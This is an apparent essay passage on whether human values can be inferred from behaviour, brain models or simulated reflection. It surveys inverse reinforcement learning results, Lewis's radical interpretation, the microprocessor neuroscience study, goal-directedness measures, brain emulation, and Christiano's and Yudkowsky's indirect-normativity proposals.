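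The question remains open, although even Kokotajlo suspected that simplicity wouldn't be enough. He expected a good theory of the brain to have many parts instead of one planner and one set of wants, and he expected people to argue about which parts an assistant should be faithful to. But he gave an example in which simplicity does seem to help. A man gives little to charity, makes sure that others see him give, and chooses ineffective charities. We could say that he cares about the poor and add an excuse for each of these facts, or we could say that he wants people to think he cares. Most of us would find the second, shorter explanation more convincing. But in comparing the two, we have already limited ourselves to ordinary human motives and left out the possibility that he wants nothing and gives by reflex.

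### Assuming that mistakes are random

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values takes normative assumptions that observation alone can't supply. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or what counts as reasonable behaviour. People must share many of them, since they often agree about one another's motives. Armstrong told Kokotajlo that two bits of information would exclude the degenerate pairs, but others nearly as bad would take their place. He thought anyone who kept excluding them would end up defining the sensible pair by hand.

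Researchers most often assume that people usually do what is best for them and that their mistakes are random. In the common version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action a is

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′)),

where the sum covers all available actions. Q(a) is the total reward that the person can expect if she takes the action and then acts as well as possible, and β measures how reliably she picks better actions. If Maria takes tea on 90 per cent of mornings, then β × (Q(tea) − Q(coffee)) = ln 9, or about 2.2. So tea is better for her, and the anti-rational pair is excluded. How much better it is depends on β, which her choices between tea and coffee don't reveal.

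The assumption that mistakes are random fails when people repeat the same mistake. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has tested such methods, told the interviewer Daniel Filan that this kind of model has to treat a systematic mistake as something the person wanted. If Maria looks through the phone every time she feels insecure, random error is a poor explanation, so the model will infer that she wants to look through it.

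### Good predictions from the wrong values

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans worked through several cases in which the assumed planner is only slightly wrong. In one, a woman has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last. A perfectly rational person would finish it on the first day or not at all, because waiting would only leave them slightly worse off. Steinhardt and Evans first inferred her values with a model that allowed only for random mistakes. After six days of waiting, this model gave a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she did finish, its estimate of how much she cared returned roughly to where it had started, because it could explain the nine days only as noise. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to the immediate present. Someone with this tendency may prefer two chocolates in 31 days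 to one in 30, and then take the single chocolate when day 30 arrives. The second model never gave a high probability to her not caring.

Choosing the most accurate model can make matters worse. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts what she does on 99 of the 100 days. A model that has her goal right but mispredicts two days is correct on 98, so a researcher who goes by accuracy will choose the model that is wrong about what she wants. The error matters once a shortcut to the goal appears, because the chosen model predicts that she will ignore it.

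Christiano's table would expose that error, since it has rows in which the shortcut exists. But Steinhardt and Evans also describe a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, real and imagined, but they think he may not value it and that an assistant shouldn't keep offering him cigarettes. One reader of their essay argued that the man does prefer to smoke and merely believes he would prefer not to, a disagreement that could remain even if the reader and the two researchers agreed about every row of the table.

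### Learning the mistakes from data

One could try to learn what mistakes people make instead of assuming them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated agents whose true rewards they knew. Each agent moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One type of agent planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would work, or discounted hyperbolically, so small rewards could tempt them on the way to large ones. Every type also had a version that made random mistakes.

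A neural network played the part of the planner. Training adjusted the network and the rewards until the two together reproduced an agent's moves. Shah and colleagues then calculated how much of the available reward someone would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards perfectly. They also measured how well each method predicted the agents' moves in new grids, with the same rewards but different walls:

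| Assumption | Reward collected, average over all agents | Moves of the perfect planner predicted in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes no mistakes | 67% | 61% |
| The agent makes only random mistakes | 80% | 60% |
| The agent is close to perfect, so the network starts as a perfect planner and then adjusts | 86% | 64% |
| The rewards are known for some grids, and the network learns the planner from those | 90% | 62% |
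| None of these | 3% | 72% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Nothing constrained the planner to be sensible, so training produced the combination of planner and rewards that best predicted behaviour, and those rewards were almost useless. Shah told Filan that random rewards would be expected to do about as well.

Assumptions about the agent's mistakes made a large difference. When an agent planned well but chose with random noise, the method that assumed no mistakes collected only about 9 per cent of the available reward. Learning the planner avoided such failures, but the networks were imprecise. When the agent planned perfectly, a network that had learned from grids with known rewards collected about 87 per cent, while an exact model of the planner collected 98 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, this imprecision loses more reward than learning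 the mistakes gains.

It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to people. All the methods that learn a planner assume that the agent plans the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. It also isn't obvious where to find tasks in which we know exactly what a person wants. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so should be worth exactly twice as much as one. But an assistant that had learned how Maria errs with lottery tickets might still be unable to predict how she errs when she feels insecure.

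### When the planner is known

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined what stays uncertain even when the researcher knows the planner. They studied perfect planning, Boltzmann rationality, and a third planner that seeks reward while keeping its choices as random as it can. Under all three, many reward functions can lead to the same policy. Skalse and Abate proved that this ambiguity does no harm if the assistant uses the inferred rewards in the environment where the researcher observed the person, but there is no such guarantee in a new environment.

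For example, suppose Maria can put a private letter in a drawer, where it has a 90 per cent chance of staying unread, or leave it on the table, where the chance is 20 per cent. Let R₁ give a reward of 1 if the letter stays unread and 0 if it doesn't. Let R₂ give 0.9 for using the drawer and 0.2 for using the table, whatever happens to the letter. The expected rewards are the same, so Maria uses the drawer in either case. If her sister then finds the key to the drawer, and the chance of a letter staying unread there falls to 10 per cent, the table is better under R₁ but the drawer is still better under R₂. An assistant that had inferred R₂ would keep putting letters in the drawer, where her sister can read them.

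A complete table of Maria's behaviour would help because it includes what she does when she knows about the key. If she then switches to the table, R₂ is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that observing a perfect planner in enough environments can resolve such ambiguity. When the planner is unknown, more environments may not help, because each degenerate pair fits all of them.

Skalse and Abate also asked how wrong the assumed planner can be before the inferred rewards become unreliable. Some errors have little effect, but even a slight error about how much the person discounts the future can make the inferred rewards very inaccurate. In the standard models, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ. Suppose Maria is just willing to give up an evening worth 1 to her for a qualification that she will get in 300 days. If γ is 0.99 a day, the qualification is worth about 20 to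 her before discounting. A researcher who assumed 0.98 would calculate about 430. Skalse and Abate found that the inferred rewards are similarly sensitive to errors about which outcomes the person's actions lead to. Many psychologists think people discount hyperbolically, in which case no single value of γ is right.

They don't expect anyone to build a fully accurate model of human mistakes, except perhaps in very narrow domains. But they cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a more accurate model of the person's biases led to smaller errors in the inferred rewards. More accurate psychological models should therefore help, though nobody can yet say how accurate they would have to be for an assistant that acts on Maria's behalf.

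### What the table leaves out

All these results start from a policy, which specifies what Maria would do in every situation. They show that her policy doesn't determine her values unless we add assumptions about how she plans. They leave open whether a complete model of Maria would determine her values, because supervenience allows two people with the same policy to have different values if they differ physically.

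Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who hits back when someone attacks him in the cockpit. If the blow was a reflex, it may reveal nothing about what he values. Philosophers and neuroscientists might try to determine whether it was a reflex by looking at what went on in his mind just before, but a record of his movements is the same either way. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise allow that the process behind someone's choices might reveal her preferences when the choices themselves can't, if someone can interpret the parts of that process. Someone with a molecular or neural model of Maria could look for such evidence, but someone with only Christiano's table could not.

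## Reading values from the mechanism

Christiano's table varies only what Maria observes, but someone with a neural or molecular model of her can also change things inside the model. Suppose Maria leaves the diary shut in every row of the table, and nobody can tell whether she respects her sister's privacy or longs to read the diary but is too timid. The model's owner could switch off the simulated Maria's fear, keep everything else the same, and see whether she opens the diary. If she does, that is evidence that Maria longs to read it.

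The experiment works only if the owner knows which neurons carry the fear and can silence them without disturbing anything else. Access to the parts therefore helps someone who can already interpret some of them.

### All the physical facts about Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his particles, his history, what causes what inside him, and what would happen to him in other circumstances. The interpreter has to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the others, not how someone could get to know Karl in practice, so he gave the interpreter unlimited time and memory. He also assumed supervenience, which implies that two physically identical Karls can't differ in what they want.

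Lewis thought that the link between the two sets of facts is our common-sense theory of persons, meaning what everybody knows about how beliefs, desires, speech and action normally go together. On his view this theory more or less defines the words, and nothing counts as Karl's desires unless it roughly fits. He therefore kept out scientific findings that go beyond common sense, because using them would change the subject. He drew six constraints from the theory:

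- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, in the interpreter's opinion, after allowing for his evidence and upbringing.
- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves. In the terms of decision theory, what he does has the highest expected utility, or ties for it.
- Truthfulness: Karl takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully. For example, he wants not to shout his word for "lion" unless a lion is there.
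- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: what Karl is disposed to say normally shows what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive.
- Triangle: Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether he expresses them in his language or the interpreter does so in hers.

Lewis preferred to start with Charity and Rationalization. The interpreter uses them to fill in Karl's beliefs and desires, treating his speech as one more kind of behaviour, and then works out what his words mean.

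These constraints supply the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behaviour. Rationalization counts against interpreting Maria as always doing the opposite of what she wants, or as acting by reflex and wanting nothing. It allows the interpretation that she wants exactly whatever she does, including looking through her partner's phone. Only Charity counts against that interpretation, because few interpreters would think that she ought to want that. Lewis admitted that "ought" here is only our opinion, and asked whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. But interpreters' opinions differ, so they may disagree about what Maria wants.

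Lewis accepted that sometimes no interpretation fits all the constraints perfectly and several compromises do about equally well. He suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example, and Maria's behaviour with the phone may be another. But he refused to believe that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints". That is how he would respond to a counterexample, but it gives no reason to think that a complete list of constraints exists.

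Lewis kept working on the theory for two decades, and Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* reconstructs the later version. In 1974 the Rationalization principle covered only what Karl actually does, but Lewis later included what Karl would do after any stream of evidence. In a simplified model, the interpreter describes Karl's beliefs with a probability function P and his basic values with a utility function U. The pair fits if, after any evidence e, Karl would do whatever has the highest expected utility according to U and P(· | e).

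Very different pairs of beliefs and desires can still fit equally well, as Lewis argued. He broke the ties with assumptions about what a person can intelligibly want. These exclude a basic craving for a saucer of mud, and a basic desire to live long unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. The assumptions directly restrict the content of desires, and the interpreter can't derive them from additional physical facts about Karl.

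### Interpreting Karl's kind

The 1974 principles make little use of what goes on inside Karl. Lewis changed this in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where he argued that we should first interpret Karl's kind, presumably human beings, and only then Karl. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. Suppose a certain hardware state means that the number 6099241494 is in register 17, because of what that state does in calculators of this model. A defective calculator can still get into that state, but the state doesn't have its usual effects. Lewis thought it would be right to say that this calculator also has the number in register 17 when it is in that state.

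By the same reasoning, Maria could long to read the diary even if she would never read it in any situation. She would have to be in a brain state that leads most people to read diaries when they feel safe. A neural model can show that she is in this state, which a table of her behaviour can't. But to interpret the state, the model's owner also needs to know what it does in other people.

This requires a way to tell when two people are in the same state. That is easy for calculators built to one design, but brains grow differently in each person. Lewis conceded in a footnote that people might differ so much in their hardware that Karl's kind contains only Karl and versions of him in other circumstances. The choice of kind can also affect the answer. Suppose Maria is in a state that leads most people to snoop, but not people brought up as strictly as she was. Whether she longs to read the diary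 then depends on which group we treat as her kind. Lewis counted such cases as a further source of indeterminacy.

### A fully known microprocessor

Lewis's interpreter could try every possible interpretation, but neuroscientists need methods that finish in a practical amount of time. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the standard methods on a microprocessor, which engineers already understood.

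Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope, traced its wiring and built a simulator that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as if they were an animal's behaviours.

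Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves numbers between small stores called registers or sends them to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, each adder contains logic gates, and each gate contains a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this description.

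One way to study a brain is to damage a part and see what the animal can no longer do. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied this method to a chip that ran three video games, disabling each transistor in turn and checking whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 others each stopped two, and 186 each stopped only one. The transistors that stopped only *Donkey Kong* belong to simple circuits such as adders and aren't specific to that game, though an unwary researcher might call them "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

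The other analyses also gave results that resemble findings about brains:

| Analysis | Result | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several distinct "types" | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples they display have no direct role in setting brightness |
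| Look for correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs are almost unrelated, but the whole group is strongly coordinated | The transistors interact in very simple ways |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions, much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* the accumulator doesn't affect the registers | The first finding is true and the second is false |
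| Summarise all the activity in six signals | Some signals follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both are real features, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording give several reasons for the failure. Each game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so damage to one part is hard to interpret. The six-signal summary assumed that the signals add up, and none of the methods searched for parts within parts. Better theories would have been the most obvious help, because researchers who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

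Transistors were also a poor place to look for *Donkey Kong* because the chip runs every game on the same circuits. The games differ in their programs, which are in memory. Maria's respect for privacy could similarly depend on many things she has learned, which her brain stores in connections it also uses for other purposes.

### What carries over to brains

In most ways the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain. A human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and neurons behave partly at random. The brain can also reorganise after an injury, so other regions may take over the work of a damaged one. On the chip, Jonas and Kording could change any transistor however they liked and rerun the same ten seconds.

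In other ways the comparison is unfair to neuroscience. Large parts of a mammal's brain are much more specialised than anything in the chip. The simulator was too slow to play the games, so the researchers saw the chip do little more than start them up, whereas neuroscientists try to choose tasks that isolate one ability. The neural processing researcher Michael Lewicki told *Communications of the ACM* that one group's failure to work out a chip doesn't mean a whole field, with decades to develop its own tools and theories, will fail with the brain. But he agreed that it is very hard to work out what a circuit does by inspecting its components, and that more data won't be enough.

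The experiment supports that narrower claim. Jonas and Kording had a complete record of the chip's parts and events, and still didn't recover its organisation from the standard analyses. The owner of Maria's neural model should expect the same difficulty. Suppose he finds some neurons that fire when she sees a diary, and she reads the diary when he silences them. He might conclude that they produce her respect for privacy when they actually let her recognise her sister's handwriting. The experiment of switching off her fear has the same weakness.

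### Comparing an agent with a device

Researchers looking for wants can start with a definition of an agent and measure how well it fits, just as those looking for an adder have to know what an adder is. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) did this in *Agents and Devices* by turning Dennett's contrast between the physical and the intentional stance into a calculation. They call a system a device when they describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by a goal that its outputs serve.

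Their method gives every possible device d a weight w(d) and every possible goal u a weight w(u). It then calculates how probable each kind of description makes the observed actions:

M(device) = Σ w(d) × P(actions | d)

M(agent) = Σ w(u) × P(actions | an agent with goal u).

If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)).

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move from two facts, which are what kind of cell it is facing and which way it last moved. There are 24 combinations of these facts and four possible moves, so there are 4²⁴ deterministic devices, or about 280 trillion. An agent has one of the balloons as its goal, and at each step it takes a best move towards it with some fixed probability, which can be anything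 from 0 to 1. The scores below are minus the natural logarithm of M, so a lower score means a better explanation:

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns towards another, if agents keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 |
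| The same path, if agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |

On the direct path, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent description about 940 times more probable than the device description. The inefficient path still counts as an agent's, because a device would be unlikely to reach a balloon so hard to get to. The last two rows describe the same moves, which count as a device's or an agent's depending on whether the researcher assumed that agents can change their minds.

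This method classifies mechanisms without examining their internal workings. Its inputs are a record of behaviour, a set of devices and a list of goals. Its outputs are a probability that the system is an agent and a probability for each goal on the list. The list introduces a normative assumption, because someone has to decide which goals are worth considering. If it contained "keep secrets safe" and "avoid getting caught", the calculation could compare the two as explanations of Maria's behaviour. Orseau and colleagues treat every rate of mistakes, from never to always, as equally likely, so the calculation would also allow for the possibility that Maria always does the opposite of what she wants. To rule that out, a researcher would have to add the assumption that people mostly do what serves their goals.

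The weights matter too. One natural choice gives shorter descriptions more weight, but a fixed piece of code can turn any description of an agent into a description of a device, so the agent description can never be shorter by more than the length of that code. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider also penalising devices for the time they take to run. Agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal, so that a 100-bit goal gets a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This correction may be reasonable, but they chose it to get sensible verdicts about what counts as an agent.

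### Measuring how far behaviour serves a goal

Later measures quantify how strongly a system pursues a given goal. MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start with a utility function U. For each achievable level of expected utility, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then choose the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The better its predictions, the more goal-directed the system is with respect to U.

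Under this definition, the measure gives a goal and its opposite the same score. Suppose U is 1 when the diary stays shut and 0 when Maria reads it, and that she leaves it shut 90 per cent of the time. The policy with an expected utility of 0.9 predicts her perfectly. If the goal is reversed, so that reading the diary is worth 1 and leaving it shut is worth 0, the same policy has an expected utility of 0.1 but is still in the set, so Maria's score doesn't change. Anyone who uses the measure to find out what she wants must also assume that people tend to pursue what they want rather than avoid it, which is roughly Lewis's Rationalization principle.

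The measure also gives zero for any goal that the system can't affect. If Maria hopes that a war on another continent will end, her hope scores zero because nothing she does affects the war. People value many things they can't affect, so a measure of goal-directedness would miss some of their values even if it worked perfectly.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) use the example of a mouse in a maze to raise further problems. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. With two mice, each may respond to what it thinks the other will do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that each measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

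Their first problem seems less serious for someone with complete data. A researcher can replace the cheese with another piece, or feed the mouse first, and see what the mouse does. Likewise, "Maria respects privacy" and "Maria respects the privacy of people she likes" make different predictions about how she treats strangers. But some descriptions will make the same predictions in every case, and then the researcher's choice of terms does decide the answer.

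Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss a method from Xu and Rivera that uses internal states. Xu and Rivera trained networks with either sparse or dense feedback, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their internal activity. The classifier labels a new network as goal-directed or not. The main assumption, built into the training labels, is that sparse feedback goes with goal-directedness. The classifier might detect a real internal difference, but it doesn't identify the goal.

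### Parts with labels and parts without

In MetaEthical.AI, June Ku proposes inferring what a person values from a model of their brain. The first step is to find the decision algorithm that best explains the brain. The next is to identify the higher-order preferences in that algorithm, which are preferences about what to prefer. For example, Maria may want to look through her partner's phone but wish she didn't want to. Using her higher-order preferences gives a result closer to the values she would endorse than to whatever she happens to want today.

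Reading Maria's values this way requires a standard for what makes one explanation of a brain better than another. It also assumes that when her preferences conflict, the higher-order one should win. That assumption is often plausible, but her wish not to want to look might come from a strict upbringing that she would reject if she thought about it.

Fitting an algorithm to the brain rules out some accounts that a table of behaviour leaves open. A brain that stores a fixed response to each cue works differently from one that predicts outcomes and compares them, even if both always produce the same behaviour. Someone with a neural model of Maria could in principle tell which way her brain works and find out whether she passes over the diary by reflex.

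The Maria who always does the opposite of what she wants is harder to exclude. Suppose her brain gives each option a firing rate and takes the option with the highest rate. We would naturally say that the rate measures how much she wants each option, but someone could say that it measures how much she dislikes each option and that she always takes the one she dislikes most. The neurons and their connections are the same on both accounts, so we need some other reason to connect a high firing rate with wanting, such as the assumption that people usually do what they want.

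Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of internal access. With white-box access, the researcher can examine every part of the system, but the parts are unlabelled. With the second kind, the parts are labelled, so she also knows that one signal is Maria's belief that her sister is out and another is Maria's desire to read the diary. If the labels are right, much of the problem of finding Maria's values is already solved. Without labels, the researcher still has to interpret what she sees, although it is more detailed than the table.

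Jonas and Kording had access to both the simulated transistors and the engineers' names for the modules and signals. They used the names to describe which regions affected which, and compared their six summary signals with 25 known ones. Without the names, they would have had six unexplained curves. Nobody can name the parts of a brain with the same confidence, because neuroscientists divide it into regions mainly by anatomy and disagree about where the divisions are.

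Labels for values are harder still because they involve a normative judgement. Suppose a signal in Maria's brain rises just before she picks up her partner's phone. A researcher who labels it "desire" rather than "compulsion" has decided that an assistant should take it into account. Even a complete recording of the signal may not show which label is correct.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

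All this assumes that somebody could have a working neural model of Maria before understanding how her brain is organised, which Byrnes doubts. He agrees that researchers should start by mapping the brain's neurons and connections. Some people expect to go straight from that map to a working copy by measuring how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, but Byrnes thinks this is harder than working out what the circuits are for and writing software that does the same things.

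One of his examples is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that controls many basic drives. While a baby is suckling, these neurons fire together every few minutes, and each burst releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin that makes milk flow. This pattern is easy to describe and to imitate in a program, but researchers took decades to reproduce it from the properties of the individual neurons. Their model had to include chemicals that the neurons release from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks describe as inputs.

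Some neurons also respond to events that happened hours ago. If you feel sick a few hours after eating something new, you may come to dislike its taste. In the brain area involved, a new taste starts two chemical changes, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. Someone who assumed these neurons respond only to the last few seconds would be unable to make sense of the data they collected.

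Byrnes's main argument is that researchers who don't know what a circuit does can't tell whether their simulation of it leaves out something important. If they know that the circuit should produce a pulse every few minutes, they can keep changing the simulation until it does. He adds that a copy may need almost as many separate measurements as there are functions to understand, because there are so many strange kinds of neuron and synapse. People have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body, so he doubts that the brain's design has more than a few thousand distinct functional parts.

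With the chip, copying came first and worked very well. The simulator reproduces the chip from its wiring, without reference to registers or adders. But the team that built the simulator had only one type of transistor to describe, and engineers already knew how that type behaves. Byrnes expects brains to lack both advantages.

Several people disputed Byrnes's argument when he published it. One proposed ignoring the details of the neurons and instead filming a mouse from every angle, recording what it senses and does, and training a neural network until it behaves the same way. This might avoid the difficulties with oxytocin and taste, but it would produce a behavioural model, without the extra evidence that a neural model provides. Another commenter trusted only copies that start from the parts, since a copy built from a theory of the brain could miss whatever the theory misses. He thought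 that understanding each part was enough, even if nobody understood the whole. That is true if the description of each part is complete, which Byrnes doubts.

Researchers haven't managed to reproduce all the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. Another reader concluded from this that copies of human brains are a long way off, and that nobody should expect them before AI surpasses people at neurology. Byrnes replied that a researcher who had worked on copying the worm was still hopeful about people, so the worm didn't settle the matter.

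Byrnes had argued for the other half of his view, that the design is within reach, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He describes a circuit of 37 logic gates that Adrian Thompson produced in the 1990s by simulated evolution. It used its components in ways no engineer would have planned, and it worked differently on supposedly identical chips. Brains evolved too, so he expects their workings to be just as strange. But a circuit that is useful to an animal must exploit some regularity in the animal's world, and he thinks people can understand that regularity. For example, decades of work haven't fully explained how about thirty neurons produce a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, but Byrnes points out that a programmer can produce a rhythm with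 one line of code.

Those thirty neurons also suggest a problem for Lewis's method. According to a book that Byrnes quotes, the same neuron can show very different activity in different animals. If that is common in human brains, it will be hard to tell when Maria is in the same state as other people.

In the same essay, Byrnes claimed that human intelligence will be easier to understand than the nervous system of a tiny worm. A commenter objected that he was comparing an abstract account of people with a molecular account of worms. Byrnes agreed that the worm is far simpler when both are described at the same level of detail. He clarified that researchers can hope to explain how a nervous system produces a behaviour they have already identified, but not every way it helps the animal survive and reproduce, because they can't tell which of its countless quirks matter.

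A researcher who asks how Maria comes to leave the diary shut is in a better position than one who wants a complete account of what Maria cares about, because the first has identified a behaviour to explain. The second is closer to the researcher who wants to explain everything about the worm. Byrnes is also most confident about the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain, which he thinks learns patterns and uses them to predict and to choose actions. He is much less confident about the older regions that he believes produce our instincts. An instinct could have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499 others, in which case there would be no tidy account of what it is for. He expects our social instincts to be especially hard to understand, and how much Maria minds about other people's secrets probably depends partly on those instincts.

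## Asking the simulated person

If a simulation of Maria is accurate enough, its owner can talk to her without understanding her social instincts. He can show her the diary and ask why she leaves it shut. He can also ask about her flatmate's phone, the medical records or any device he makes up, and give her a year to think before she answers. Her respect for privacy still shapes her answers, but she applies it to each case herself, so nobody else has to find the pattern.

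Christiano once wrote that he doubted he could learn more about his own preferences than someone else could by asking him questions. He thought the answers could cover a lot, including things he would consider bad even if he liked them at the time, and preferences that depend on facts he doesn't know. He didn't expect the answers to form a utility function.

### Setting up the interview

The owner has to make several choices before Maria says anything. One is her starting state, which might be a quiet Monday or an hour after a row with her partner. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay, gives the example of hunger. Hungry people are less generous and think less clearly, which is a reason to simulate someone who never gets hungry. But knowing what hunger is like is part of why people care about others who are hungry.

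He also has to choose the questions. Maria might answer yes both when he asks her to predict what she would do ("Would you read your sister's diary?") and when he asks her to judge it ("Would it be wrong to read it?"). Then he has to decide how long she reflects, what she can look up and whom she can talk to.

If he runs her more than once, he needs a rule for combining the answers. Suppose he puts 100 copies of Maria through different months of reflection, then asks each whether couples should be free to look through each other's phones. Sixty say yes but don't care much, while the other forty say no and care three times as strongly. A majority vote gives yes, but weighting the answers by strength gives no, by 120 to 60. If the assistant may act only where all the copies agree, it does nothing in this case.

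### Christiano's formalisation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity. Instead of writing down what an AI should value, its designers describe a process for working that out. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an article on a website about AI alignment, defines the utility of a possible world w as

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

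In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a process mathematically precise. He thought the result was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction, though he didn't think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

His own summary, *formalizing value extrapolation*, explains the main parts of the definition. H is a mathematical description of one person's brain, which the definition picks out by searching for a model that explains recordings of that brain. T is an ideal computer with unlimited memory and speed. The person described by H uses T for as long as she likes and finally outputs a number between 0 and 1, called U, which the AI tries to make as large as possible.

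An AI can affect a number defined in this way because the person can use T to simulate worlds like Earth, including the AI itself, and see what the AI does there. She can then output a high number if it acted well and a low one if it didn't, which gives an AI that understands this a reason to act well.

No real computer is unlimited, so the AI can't carry out the whole calculation. It has to reason about the result, as mathematicians do with numbers too large to compute. "Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem" compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody could count them, but a standard theorem implies that roughly one number in 9 × 10²⁹ below that limit is prime. Similarly, an AI might be confident that the person would give a world full of torture a low score, without knowing what else she would conclude.

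A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* doubted that an AI could get even this far. Suppose the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings, a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back into the data. The definition could still specify H with an instruction to try every possible recording until one matched the code. U would be the same number, and people could still tell that torture would score badly, but the AI couldn't work this out from the definition. Christiano replied that the AI could use the models people have of one another, or ask them. The commenter wondered what the AI could ask, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally.

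Mitchell Porter objected to the whole strategy in *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, also from 2012. He wanted researchers to find out how people make decisions, idealise that process by its own standards, and build the result into an AI. He complained that Christiano's plan hands this work to simulated people and leaves the details of the extrapolation unspecified. The plan does both intentionally. One reply was that researchers seemed to have a workable approach only to the indirect problem, and that Porter was welcome to produce one for the direct problem.

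### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had already proposed a version for all of humanity. He starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky's extrapolated Fred knows more, has had more time to think, and is closer to the person Fred wishes he were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies killing. If Fred would be horrified by his plan once the hatred faded, then killing Steve isn't part of his volition. The extrapolation also has to include other people, because Fred wouldn't normally form his views alone.

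Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far anyone can rely on the result. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them:

| Measure | Meaning | How it might apply to Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The extrapolation has several likely outcomes | A week alone leads her to one view about secrets between couples, and an argument with her sister leads her to another |
| Muddle | Her wishes contradict themselves | She would resent her partner for hiding his password, and resent him for telling her it |
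| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the outcome to her present self | She might agree at once, need years of persuading, or find the outcome incomprehensible |

He wanted all three to weaken a positive instruction faster than they weaken a warning. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that is probably a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it may not be a reason to fill our lives with cheesecake.

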